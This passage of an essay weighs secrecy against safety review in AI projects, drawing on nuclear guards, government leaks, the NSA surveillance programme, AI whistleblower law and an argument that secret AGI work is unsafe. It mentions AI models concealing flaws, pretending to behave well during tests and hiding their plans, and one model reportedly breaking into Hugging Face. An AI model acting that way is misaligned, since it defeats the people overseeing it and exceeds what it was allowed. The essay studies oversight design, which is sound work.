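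An AI company might similarly approve a more dangerous use of a model because 20 reviewers had examined it. On the earlier numbers, five reviewers miss 59 per cent of flaws and 20 miss 12 per cent, so the company would have to take on about five times as many dangerous flaws to cancel the benefit of the larger group. That seems unlikely for ordinary decisions, but more plausible if a good review persuades the company to start a new kind of project.

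Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, accepted that guards affect one another but questioned how much. Bunn (2004) explains in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's calculation began with a guard who was 75 per cent effective. Each extra guard then took 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards together were useless. If each extra guard instead reduced everyone's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current value, six guards together would be about 91 per cent effective. Bunn knew of no public data that could settle which assumption was right, and suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already staged. Sagan later told a panel recorded by CISAC (2017), a research centre at Stanford, that he and Bunn had realised how little good empirical work on insider threats existed.

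A simulation can show what Sagan's argument depends on, though it cannot fill that gap. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates a site whose managers hire more guards whenever security seems too low. Security improved at first, then fell before it reached the level they wanted, because the number of guards grew while the site's capacity to supervise them stayed the same. Shirking made the decline worse. Overconfidence alone did not reverse the gains, but it left the site more exposed to a disloyal guard. A project that doubled its reviewers without adding anyone to vet them would make the mistake that the simulation assumes.

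Bunn also gave reasons why a larger guard force might be safer. It has enough people to keep two present for every critical task, and 20 guards can overpower one traitor more easily than five can. The second advantage does not apply to reviewers who know a training method, because once one of them has told a rival about it, the others cannot undo the leak.

### Spies and depth of access

The leak formula counts a careless remark and a spy's full report as the same event. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on security risks from trusted people and AI systems, argues that the most dangerous insiders are those recruited and directed by a capable outside power. Suppose a reviewer has a one-in-500 chance each year of letting something slip, which does one unit of harm, and a one-in-5,000 chance of being a spy who does 1,000 units. Careless talk is then ten times as common as spying,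 but spying causes 100 times as much expected harm. Halving the chance of admitting a spy would therefore reduce expected harm far more than halving careless talk.

Dean's forecast for AI 2027 assumed much more spying. Even at the low end of its range, where half a per cent of the people with access are spies, a group of 300 builders would have a 78 per cent chance of containing at least one. Adding 20 reviewers would raise this only to 80 per cent. A second spy can still add to the damage, as when the Soviet Union could compare Fuchs's account with Hall's.

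These figures also assume that spies are distributed randomly among the staff. A foreign intelligence service would look for the easiest person to recruit, and that could be a reviewer if the project had vetted its builders more thoroughly than its reviewers. Bunn had a similar worry about nuclear sites hiring guards in a hurry, because the sites might cut short the background checks.

People hired to protect something can themselves be a threat to it. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite a database in which guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. This does not show that guards were more likely to steal than other employees, because the figure does not account for how many employees were guards. They also describe the murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984 by two of her bodyguards. One was a recent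 addition, after officials had increased her security in response to death threats. The other was a long-serving favourite, so refusing all newcomers would not have removed the danger.

How much a reviewer can see changes both sides of the condition. Suppose Heron's full training recipe would be worth $100 million to a rival, and the one sentence about the penalty for suspicious reasoning would be worth $1 million. If a reviewer has a one in 500 chance of leaking each year, a reviewer who knows only the sentence adds an expected loss of about $2,000 a year, while one who knows the full recipe adds about $200,000.

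Suppose the sentence raises the reviewer's chance of finding the flaw from almost zero to 50 per cent, and the rest of the recipe raises it to 60 per cent. The sentence is an excellent bargain. The rest of the recipe adds ten percentage points for an extra $198,000 a year, which is worthwhile only if F is more than about $2 million. Even a small chance of a flaw that could lead to a catastrophe would justify this cost, but a small chance of one that might merely embarrass the company probably would not.

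The same calculation suggests that a project should give people different levels of access, perhaps telling 20 people the sentence and one or two the recipe. But the project can calculate the value of the sentence only because someone has already recognised that the penalty matters. Nobody can estimate with much confidence what else a reviewer with deeper access might find.

### Wider access after 11 September

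After the 2001 attacks, the US government let more people see secret information. Different agencies had known pieces of the plot. By March 2000 the CIA had learned that one of the future hijackers had flown to Los Angeles, but the FBI began looking for him only in late August 2001. Like a safety reviewer, an analyst searching for a plot cannot always say beforehand which fact will matter.

The 9/11 Commission criticised a system in which agencies guarded information too closely and faced no penalty for failing to share it. It wanted a network that controlled access to the data itself, instead of relying on controls over who could enter.

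Chelsea Manning's access was much broader than that. In 2010 Manning, a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks more than 250,000 American diplomatic cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. She could reach the cables because the State Department shared them on a secret network that the military also used. Some of this material could have helped her understand Iraq, but she could also download cables from embassies all over the world, and nobody had asked her to check them for mistakes or missed warnings.

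On a network of that size, a leak is likely even if the people on it are very trustworthy. If half a million people can reach a file, and each leaks at Grimes's lowest rate of about four in a million a year, the leak formula gives an 87 per cent chance of a leak within a year. Careful vetting can make p very small, but it cannot make up for giving access to hundreds of thousands of people who do not need the file.

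Manning's disclosures did lead to a kind of review. They included a video of an American helicopter attack in Baghdad that killed two Reuters employees, and people around the world could judge what the crew had done. But outsiders could examine the attack only because the secrecy had failed, and the same disclosures exposed a great deal of unrelated material.

Jack Teixeira had even less reason to read what he leaked. He maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, a job that gave him access to the Pentagon's top-secret network. He posted secret documents on Discord, a chat service, until his arrest in April 2023. According to Defense One (2023), the Air Force's inspector general found that people in his position needed access to the system but not to the intelligence on it. Staff had mistaken permission to use the network for a need to know what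 was on it.

Neither leaker was a safety reviewer, so these cases are weak evidence of how often reviewers leak, but they show how a project can take on the risk of wider access and get no review in return. Teixeira was not looking for errors in the intelligence, so d was effectively zero and no value of F could have justified letting him read it. Manning's access had some analytical value, but most of what she could reach was far outside her work. The benefits of sharing after 2001 are also harder to see than the leaks. If an analyst stopped a plot because she had read another agency's report, the public may never have heard about it.

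Teixeira's colleagues had a better chance of preventing harm than any added reviewer, because they repeatedly noticed what he was doing. If any of them had come forward, security officials would probably have restricted his access, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). The detection formula counts a danger as found once a single person sees it. Several people in this unit saw it, but *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (Benjamin, 2023) reports that members intentionally failed to pass on their concerns.

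## Who decides which reviewers are admitted, and how a concern gets out

Teixeira's colleagues could have reported him to any security officer. A safety reviewer at an AI company is in a harder position, because she can't see a danger inside a compartment until someone admits her to it, and she may then report it only to people the compartment's rules allow. Those people often want the project to go ahead.

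### The gatekeeper's conflict of interest

A gatekeeper who wants a project to proceed has a conflict of interest, because they can keep out the people most likely to object and cite security as the reason. That reason always has some truth to it, since every extra person adds some risk of a leak. People outside the compartment usually know too little to tell whether it is the real reason.

The person who admits reviewers can weaken a review without meaning to. Suppose the manager of the twelve people who trained Heron can admit one reviewer. One candidate approved the last six models she examined, and the other held up two of those six for weeks. The manager believes Heron is safe, so he expects the second candidate to waste time and picks the first. If he always chooses this way, he ends up with reviewers who rarely find anything. If each of 20 reviewers has a one-in-50 chance of finding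 a flaw instead of one in ten, the chance that at least one of them finds it drops from 88 to 33 per cent, while they are just as likely to leak.

A ban on self-nomination, like the US Defense Department's, can make this worse, because a sceptic who suspects a problem has to wait for someone inside to nominate her.

### One lawyer for a surveillance programme

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the director of the CIA asked Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA, whether the NSA could do more against terrorism. Hayden said that it could not under its existing powers, and described what it might do with broader powers. That October President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept international communications without a court order if it had reason to believe that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliated group. A 1978 law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), normally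 required an order from a secret court for such interception.

The same authorisation covered other activities that the government kept secret for longer. They included the collection of domestic phone records, according to the ACLU's *Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2015).

Most of what the public knows about the programme's legal review comes from the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Inspectors General of the DOJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, 2009), for which the five agencies' internal investigators interviewed about 200 people. Alberto Gonzales, who had been Bush's White House counsel, told them that the president wanted a "close hold" on the programme. Bush personally decided whether anyone not needed to run the programme could be told about it, including Justice Department officials, so he chose the legal reviewers of a programme he had ordered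 himself.

From October 2001 to May 2003, the only official he admitted from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises presidents on what the law allows, was John Yoo, a deputy there. Jay Bybee, who ran the office for most of that time, never got access. He said he was surprised and "a little disappointed" to learn from the news that Yoo had worked on the programme. The office normally put its legal opinions through rigorous peer review, but none of Yoo's colleagues there were allowed to see his opinions on the programme.

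Outside the FBI, only two Justice Department officials besides Yoo had access in this period. One was the attorney general, John Ashcroft, who approved the first authorisation on the day he learned of the programme. In November, after the programme had begun, Yoo finished his first opinion on whether it was legal.

Hayden meanwhile gathered 80 to 90 people in a conference room at the NSA and explained what the president had authorised. They had to run the programme, so they had a stronger claim to know about it than a second lawyer did, but any of them could have leaked it. At the invented rate of one leak a year per 500 people, a group of 90 has a 16.5 per cent chance of at least one leak in a year, and adding three lawyers would raise that to 17 per cent.

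Ashcroft asked the White House to read in his deputy and his chief of staff, but it did not agree. Gonzales recalled Ashcroft calling this "inconvenient", but said he never got the sense that it affected the quality of the legal advice. The inspectors general could not establish how hard Ashcroft had pressed, because neither he nor Yoo gave them an interview.

No law required Ashcroft's signature, but Gonzales said the White House wanted it because it reassured the NSA and the private companies that were helping, and would be useful if Congress or an inspector general ever investigated. A signature can serve these purposes even if the signer has misunderstood the programme.

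Bush renewed the programme about every 45 days, relying partly on a memorandum about the terrorist threat. The CIA analysts who first wrote these memoranda did not know that the programme existed. When they had finished, the CIA director's chief of staff added a paragraph that a senior White House official had originally supplied. It said that the terrorists were able and intended to attack the United States again, and recommended that the surveillance continue. CIA lawyers then checked that the memorandum made a compelling case for renewal, and asked the analysts for more information about the threat if it did not. Even if the analysts described the threat accurately, nobody could ask them whether the programme was a good way to meet it.

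### What the next lawyers found

When Yoo left in May 2003, the White House chose Patrick Philbin, another Justice Department official, to advise on the programme. By August, when it had been running for 22 months, Philbin was taking his concerns about Yoo's opinions to Ashcroft. He also persuaded the vice president's lawyer, David Addington, to give Jack Goldsmith access to the programme. Goldsmith took over Bybee's job that October.

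Yoo had argued that FISA did not restrict the president in wartime. He did not mention that the act allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress had thought about wartime and set a limit. He also left out *Youngstown*, a leading case on how far a president can act against the wishes of Congress. In that 1952 case, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Yoo also described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately, so his opinions could not show that those activities were legal.

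A lawyer could have found the first two omissions without learning any secrets. Yoo had already written opinions on hypothetical kinds of surveillance that autumn, and could have asked colleagues a hypothetical question about FISA in wartime. Only someone who knew what the NSA was doing could have noticed the inaccurate descriptions, which became central to the dispute that followed. Ashcroft had not noticed them, and wrote in May 2004 that he had been approving the programme under a mistaken impression of the NSA's activities until Philbin and Goldsmith explained them.

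### The confrontation of March 2004

In January 2004 the White House agreed to read in James Comey, the new deputy attorney general. Comey thought the criticisms were right, and Ashcroft accepted them on 4 March. Later that day Ashcroft went into hospital with severe pancreatitis, and Comey became acting attorney general. The authorisation was due to expire a week later.

Goldsmith and Philbin told Gonzales and Addington on 6 March that some of the activities had to stop. Three days later, Vice President Dick Cheney and the intelligence chiefs discussed the problem at the White House without Comey, Goldsmith or Philbin. According to notes by FBI director Robert Mueller, Cheney suggested that the president might have to go ahead without the Justice Department's approval. Mueller replied that he could have a problem with that. The White House invited the three critics to a second meeting that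 day, where Cheney warned Comey that he would be risking thousands of lives.

On 10 March the White House briefed eight leaders of Congress, again with nobody from the Justice Department in the room. Gonzales said there was a consensus that the programme should continue. Three of the leaders, including Nancy Pelosi, later denied this.

That evening Gonzales and the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, took the new authorisation to Ashcroft's hospital room. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin were already there. Comey later told the Senate that Ashcroft repeated the legal objections from his bed, said that he was not the attorney general and pointed to Comey, the acting attorney general. The next morning Bush renewed the programme anyway, and Gonzales certified it in place of the attorney general.

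Comey, Goldsmith and Mueller all drafted letters resigning or threatening to resign. On 12 March Comey met President Bush and explained the objections. Comey thought from Bush's response that the president's staff had not fully informed him, although they had known of the problem for weeks. Five days later Bush decided to end some of the activities and modify others.

Getting access was not enough for the critics, because the officials who opposed them also decided who attended the meetings. The president seems to have been worse informed as a result. The critics prevailed by threatening to resign, and the threat mattered because it came from the heads of the FBI and the Justice Department. The public did not hear Comey's account of the quarrel until he testified in May 2007. An AI company could replace a junior safety reviewer fairly easily, and she would have signed an agreement not to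 explain why she left.

### The case for a close hold

The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that it was "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on one lawyer for the first legal assessment, and that the White House's limits on access had undermined the department's ability to do its job. In the National Security Archive's *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), the archive's general counsel argued that the public had to see the legal opinions, several of which were still secret, to avoid the same mistakes. The archive was suing for their release.

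But the NSA's lawyers and inspector general were reviewing the programme all along. The inspector general's staff checked a sample of files to see whether analysts had good reasons for choosing their targets, and found no evidence of intentional misuse. The lawyers believed the programme was lawful. Hayden and his successor briefed members of Congress and their aides about 49 times, including 17 times before the press revealed the programme. Hayden said nobody at those briefings ever suggested stopping it.

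Most of the NSA's checks tested whether staff were obeying the president's order. Those checks could not show whether the order itself was legal, which the Justice Department had to decide. Hayden took Ashcroft's signature as assurance that the order was lawful, but Ashcroft had signed on the day he first heard of the programme. An AI company could make a similar mistake if many reviewers checked that staff were following a safety case but only the case's author could question its assumptions.

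The White House's reasons for secrecy justified hiding the programme's methods and targets from the public much better than they justified refusing the attorney general's request to tell his own deputy. Gonzales told the Senate in 2006 that the president decided who got access because the programme was so important. Terrorists who learned how the NSA was listening could have changed how they communicated. The programme stayed secret for four years, until The New York Times published part of it in December 2005.

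The inspectors general did not find that Bush or his staff had excluded lawyers to avoid objections. Bybee had been enthusiastic about hiring Yoo and might well have approved his work. The White House picked Philbin itself, and he turned out to be a critic, so a gatekeeper cannot always predict who will object. On the other hand, Yoo was well connected in the White House and wrote in a book that he shared the administration's general constitutional philosophy. The motive remains uncertain, but the legal mistakes would have lasted just as long if leaks had been the White House's only concern.

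The tight secrecy also made the programme less useful. CIA officials complained that access went to too many senior managers and too few of the analysts who could have used the results. Prosecutors often have to give defendants evidence that might help them, but no terrorism prosecutor had access until mid-2004. For more than two years, the lawyers best placed to ask whether the programme had produced such evidence did not know about it.

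Much of this became public slowly. According to the Justice Department's inspector general, the government released part of the classified report by the inspectors general in 2015, only after The New York Times sued for it.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

At an AI company, the managers who decide who may know a secret usually also decide what counts as leaking it. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He had worked on its superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had fired him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information.

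Aschenbrenner gave his version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had written a document of ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human mind can. After removing a reference to a future computing cluster, he sent the document to three outside researchers for comment, which he said was normal at the company. When he asked what confidential information remained, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He did not think this was secret, because the company had already announced a four-year planning horizon for his team's work.

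He also described an earlier dispute over a 2023 memo in which he had called OpenAI's defences against foreign theft of its weights and algorithmic secrets "egregiously insufficient". After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some of the company's directors, and the personnel department gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him that the earlier warning was why he was being fired rather than warned again. A company lawyer had also asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company.

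OpenAI denied that Aschenbrenner's concerns about security had led to his departure. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted by The Star, reports that OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated his concerns but disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. She objected in particular to his description of the security incident. CryptoSlate quotes her as saying that OpenAI had dealt with it and told its board before he joined. Aschenbrenner remembered it as happening a few weeks after he wrote his memo, so either they meant different incidents or one of them was wrong.

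The New York Times article reported that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The hacker stole details of the company's technology from staff discussions but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. In April 2023, executives told employees about the break-in. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer information.

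If Aschenbrenner described the shared document fully, a rival could have learned very little from it. But OpenAI had a fair objection to one employee deciding alone which parts of an internal document outsiders could see. He had removed the details he thought were sensitive, and the company thought he had left one in.

His account of the memo is more worrying for safety review. A company's directors are supposed to supervise its managers, so a memo to the board stays inside the company. If managers can punish staff for writing to the board, they control what their own supervisors find out, much as Bush's staff controlled which objections reached him.

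OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that her former colleagues will have noticed. They may be right about the effect on colleagues even if the company's account is true.

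### Trade secrets and the right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff speak about risks. The letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), said that broad confidentiality agreements allowed the signatories to raise concerns only with the companies that might be at fault. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

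The letter set out four principles. Companies should not forbid criticism about risks or take away people's shares for making it. They should set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They should let staff raise concerns with any of these, or with the public, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected". And they should not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about a risk after other routes have failed.

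William Saunders distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He describes a trade secret as information about how a company's systems work that a competitor could use to copy them. Confidential information is anything the company has not made public, which includes trade secrets but also internal discussions and safety measures that give it no commercial advantage. A reviewer could therefore tell a regulator, without revealing a trade secret, that managers had ignored her report.

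She would have more difficulty with Heron. Her whole concern may be that training penalised suspicious reasoning, and that fact may also be a trade secret. The third principle would probably let her describe it to a regulator in confidence, since that could count as appropriate protection, but not to a newspaper. The fourth might let her publish it once every other route had failed, because Saunders defines confidential information to include trade secrets. The letter does not say which principle takes precedence. Its signatories accepted that if the company has a proper anonymous process, people should use it before going public.

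### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the largest AI models, bars developers from using any rule or contract to stop certain employees from telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger. The provision makes no exception for trade secrets, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The attorney general may share reports with other parts of government, but must first strongly consider any risk to trade secrets or security. The public cannot demand to see the reports.

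The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

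The protection depends on a person's job:

| Person | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| "Covered employee", responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate |
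| Any other employee | A breach of the law, including SB 53 | A government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
| Contractor | Nothing under SB 53 | Nobody under SB 53 |

A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The developer must update the person who made a report every month, and show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It may exclude an officer or director who is accused in a report from seeing that report and the response. The law thus gives safety staff a way to reach the board that managers cannot lawfully block.

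An employee who sues over retaliation must show that her report probably contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her the same way without the report. If the law had existed in 2023 and had covered Aschenbrenner's memo, OpenAI might have had to prove that it would have fired him for the shared document alone. The law would have covered the memo only if he had reason to believe that poor security posed a danger as large as the law requires.

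LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from early 2026, finds many gaps. It is unclear whether "covered employee" means a small safety team or anyone who works on security. The law appears not to cover reports of a danger that would kill 49 people, whereas New York protects people who report a significant danger to even one person. The law does not protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes, though a lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more.

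The legislature left contractors out of the whistleblower protections late in the process, as a California Assembly committee analysis records. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. Companies often hire contractors to attack their models to find weaknesses, so the law omits some of the people most likely to find a danger. The same amendments let companies withhold risk assessments of internally used models from the public. The largest developers instead send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

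Government secrecy could override some of these protections. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so an employee who wanted to report federal activity might first have to show that it was unlawful, the question Yoo's opinions got wrong. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If the NSA put its proposed limits on cryptography research into such a contract, researchers on the small team might lose their right to take a concern to California's attorney general.

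### Changes in 2026

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to have the internal channel. LawAI counted only OpenAI among them that month, based on public information about revenue and computing power, though other companies have very probably qualified since. The attorney general's first annual summary of employees' reports is due from January 2027, so outsiders do not yet know how many people have used the law.

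Congress was considering broader protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the need with the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned a government body.

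Other proposals could weaken California's protections. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so employees could lose its protections unless Congress replaced them. Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups had opposed such a measure in December 2025 because it threatened whistleblowers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" in a letter asking the Senate to keep states free to go beyond federal rules.

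### What someone outside the compartment could report

Whistleblower laws are most useful to people who have seen the danger. The CIA analysts who wrote about terrorist threats had nothing to report, because they did not know the surveillance programme existed. Bybee was in much the same position, although he was Yoo's boss.

A reviewer who knows that a compartment exists but cannot enter it has slightly more information. One of Heron's forty reviewers might suspect that the training method had taught the model to hide its plans. She would need reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic danger to get legal protection for reporting it, and not knowing how a model was trained is weak evidence that it is dangerous. She could use the anonymous internal channel, which requires only good faith. But LawAI points out that legal protection against retaliation still requires reasonable cause, so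 she might have no claim if the company identified and punished her.

She would have a stronger case if the company had promised her access. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they review risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Suppose the company's framework says people outside the training team examine how training affected a model's written reasoning. Any of the forty would know they had asked about the training and been refused. If nobody else had done the examination, the company would have broken the law, and any employee with reason to believe this could report it without revealing or even knowing the secret. The attorney general could then sue for up to $1 million per violation.

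But the company writes its own framework and could avoid the problem by promising only an "appropriate" review. It may also remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes, though it must explain why and keep the originals for five years.

SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from looking for the author of an anonymous report, but the forty reviewers would at least be somewhat harder to identify because there are more of them. If the report complained that managers had refused to explain the training method, any of the forty could have written it. One of the twelve people who trained Heron could describe the penalty itself, which would help an investigator far more, but the company would have only twelve people to suspect.

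## The argument that a secret AI project would be unsafe

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked his OpenAI shares to stay free to criticise the company, argued in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025) that nobody should build the most capable AI systems in secret. By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task, and he thought there was a good chance that someone would train one before the end of the decade.

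His argument about safety has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The strongest AI systems will exist inside a silo for some months before the public hears of them. Only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff will know what the systems can do.
2. Only a few dozen people will have the job of finding out whether to trust these systems.
3. A similarly small group, made up of company leaders and a few people from the White House, will decide which warnings to take seriously and which remedies cost too much.
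4. Some failures lead a system to stop people from noticing and correcting them, and hurried development will probably produce at least a few of these.
5. The group will therefore most likely trust a system that it should not.

Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after first developing it. He expected them to hide AGI for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. They would also need fewer people than earlier secret projects did, since AI would do much of the research.

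He thought the company would tell the White House about the project to protect itself against whistleblowers. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might close it, but one whom the company had already briefed and asked for help against Chinese spies would be more likely to call the whistleblower a traitor. The president would also lack the expertise to judge the safety case, and would hesitate to bring in many experts because any of them might leak.

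The small group would have to decide, for example, whether a system that behaves well is only pretending, and whether to spend time and money retraining it so that people could follow its thoughts. Kokotajlo compares such questions with the physicists' worry about igniting the atmosphere, but expects AI companies to do fewer calculations and more speculating.

He gives rough odds in a footnote, but they are hard to use because they add up to 95 per cent and include failure types numbered 0 and 6, although his list runs from 1 to 5. The list is more helpful. A system might have goals that its makers never intended, or lose the right goals when its circumstances change. It might understand its goals differently from its makers, or pursue them exactly as intended and cause a disaster that nobody foresaw. It might also share its makers' vices, such as recklessness, which the company's own reviewers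 would be badly placed to notice.

### Whether the strongest models stay in a silo

By late 2026 the leading companies did have models well ahead of anything they had released, as Mills reported, but they had discussed them publicly. Anthropic announced that one had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of mathematical proofs. Kokotajlo may have underestimated how strongly the need for customers and investors motivates companies to publicise such results. The results gave outsiders a rough idea of how capable the models were, but almost no evidence about whether to trust them.

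The project would also be less siloed if thousands of employees could use an unreleased model, since some of them might notice behaviour that a few dozen testers had missed.

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This is more outside access than one would expect from Kokotajlo's first premise, but METR is only one organisation, and its access depended on the companies' consent.

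### Whether a few dozen judges are too few

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether outsiders would improve a project's safety work. At first he sees no advantage either way, because secrecy stops outside experts from making a system more powerful as well as from making it safer.

He then gives two reasons why safety might gain more from outsiders. The first is that people can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get less objective feedback. A company that overrates its model's programming skill will find out when the programs don't work, but it may not find out if it overrates the model's honesty. The second is that everyone benefits from safety, while the developer gets most of the benefit from a more powerful model, so outsiders may put more of their effort into safety than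 the developer would. He adds that the opposite could be true for a project with unusually altruistic members, because outsiders might care less about safety than they do.

METR's work gives Bostrom's point about self-deception some support. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI doing AI research, and found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about model use. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to its questions. These criticisms had to come from someone who had not written the report and who knew how surveys go wrong, but that person did not need to know any secret training methods.

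METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the August report and was closer to Anthropic's own view. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside reviewer can therefore agree with a company about the level of risk and still disagree about whether its models have crossed a warning threshold.

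Adding reviewers will help little if they share the builders' assumptions. People who study AI safety read the same papers, and some have worked at the companies they would be reviewing. Kokotajlo's argument is stronger if the extra reviewers include people from other fields, such as statisticians or computer security specialists.

The Manhattan Project is weak evidence that a secret AI project could review its own safety well enough. It had recruited much of its field's talent, so it lost less outside criticism through secrecy than an AI company would. Even then, only a few of its physicists checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, which suggests that having the right experts on staff does not ensure they are consulted.

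### Who decides which warnings count

Kokotajlo concedes that, even with wider access, the same "tiny group of biased people" would still settle the important trade-offs. He hopes they would at least hear a more representative range of opinions first. One reader of his essay was more pessimistic, arguing that whoever chooses a superhuman system's goals holds the power, and that no method exists for letting humanity as a whole choose those goals.

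Employees at the companies told Mills that they feared executives would put profits before safety, and several thought executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. These employees are unnamed, and executives may know things that the staff do not. But the complaints concern the step in Kokotajlo's argument that extra testers do least to fix, because a review makes no difference if an executive dismisses the flaw it finds.

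People who put security first have noticed the same problem. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists about how the United States might run a secure national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they warn that security would keep the group controlling such a project small. One researcher, talking about OpenAI, told them that "at some point the silo might be literally" its president, Greg Brockman.

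The proposed remedies would operate within the secret project. Leaders responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI would each have to approve major decisions. At least one full-time technical expert would watch for signs that the project was losing control of its models, report directly to its leaders and have some authority over what the project built and used. Overseers would talk to researchers directly and constantly, because dozens of people in government and the companies had complained that companies' policy teams filtered what officials heard.

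These measures would make it harder for one executive to suppress a warning, and they would add only a few people who could leak secrets. They would be less effective against a mistake that everyone inside the project shared. They also rely on the project's leaders to respect the checks after those leaders have gained a great deal of power, which is why Harris and Harris want the checks in place before anyone needs them.

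### Failures that hide themselves

A few dozen reviewers might well be enough if the system does not hide its flaws. Suppose 36 reviewers each have an independent one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds it is about 98 per cent. If the system conceals the flaw so well that each reviewer has only a one-in-a-thousand chance, the group's chance falls to about 3.5 per cent. Ten thousand reviewers, each with that same one-in-a-thousand chance, would almost certainly find it.

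But their chances of noticing a problem may not be independent, because a model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them could give ten thousand people the same false impression.

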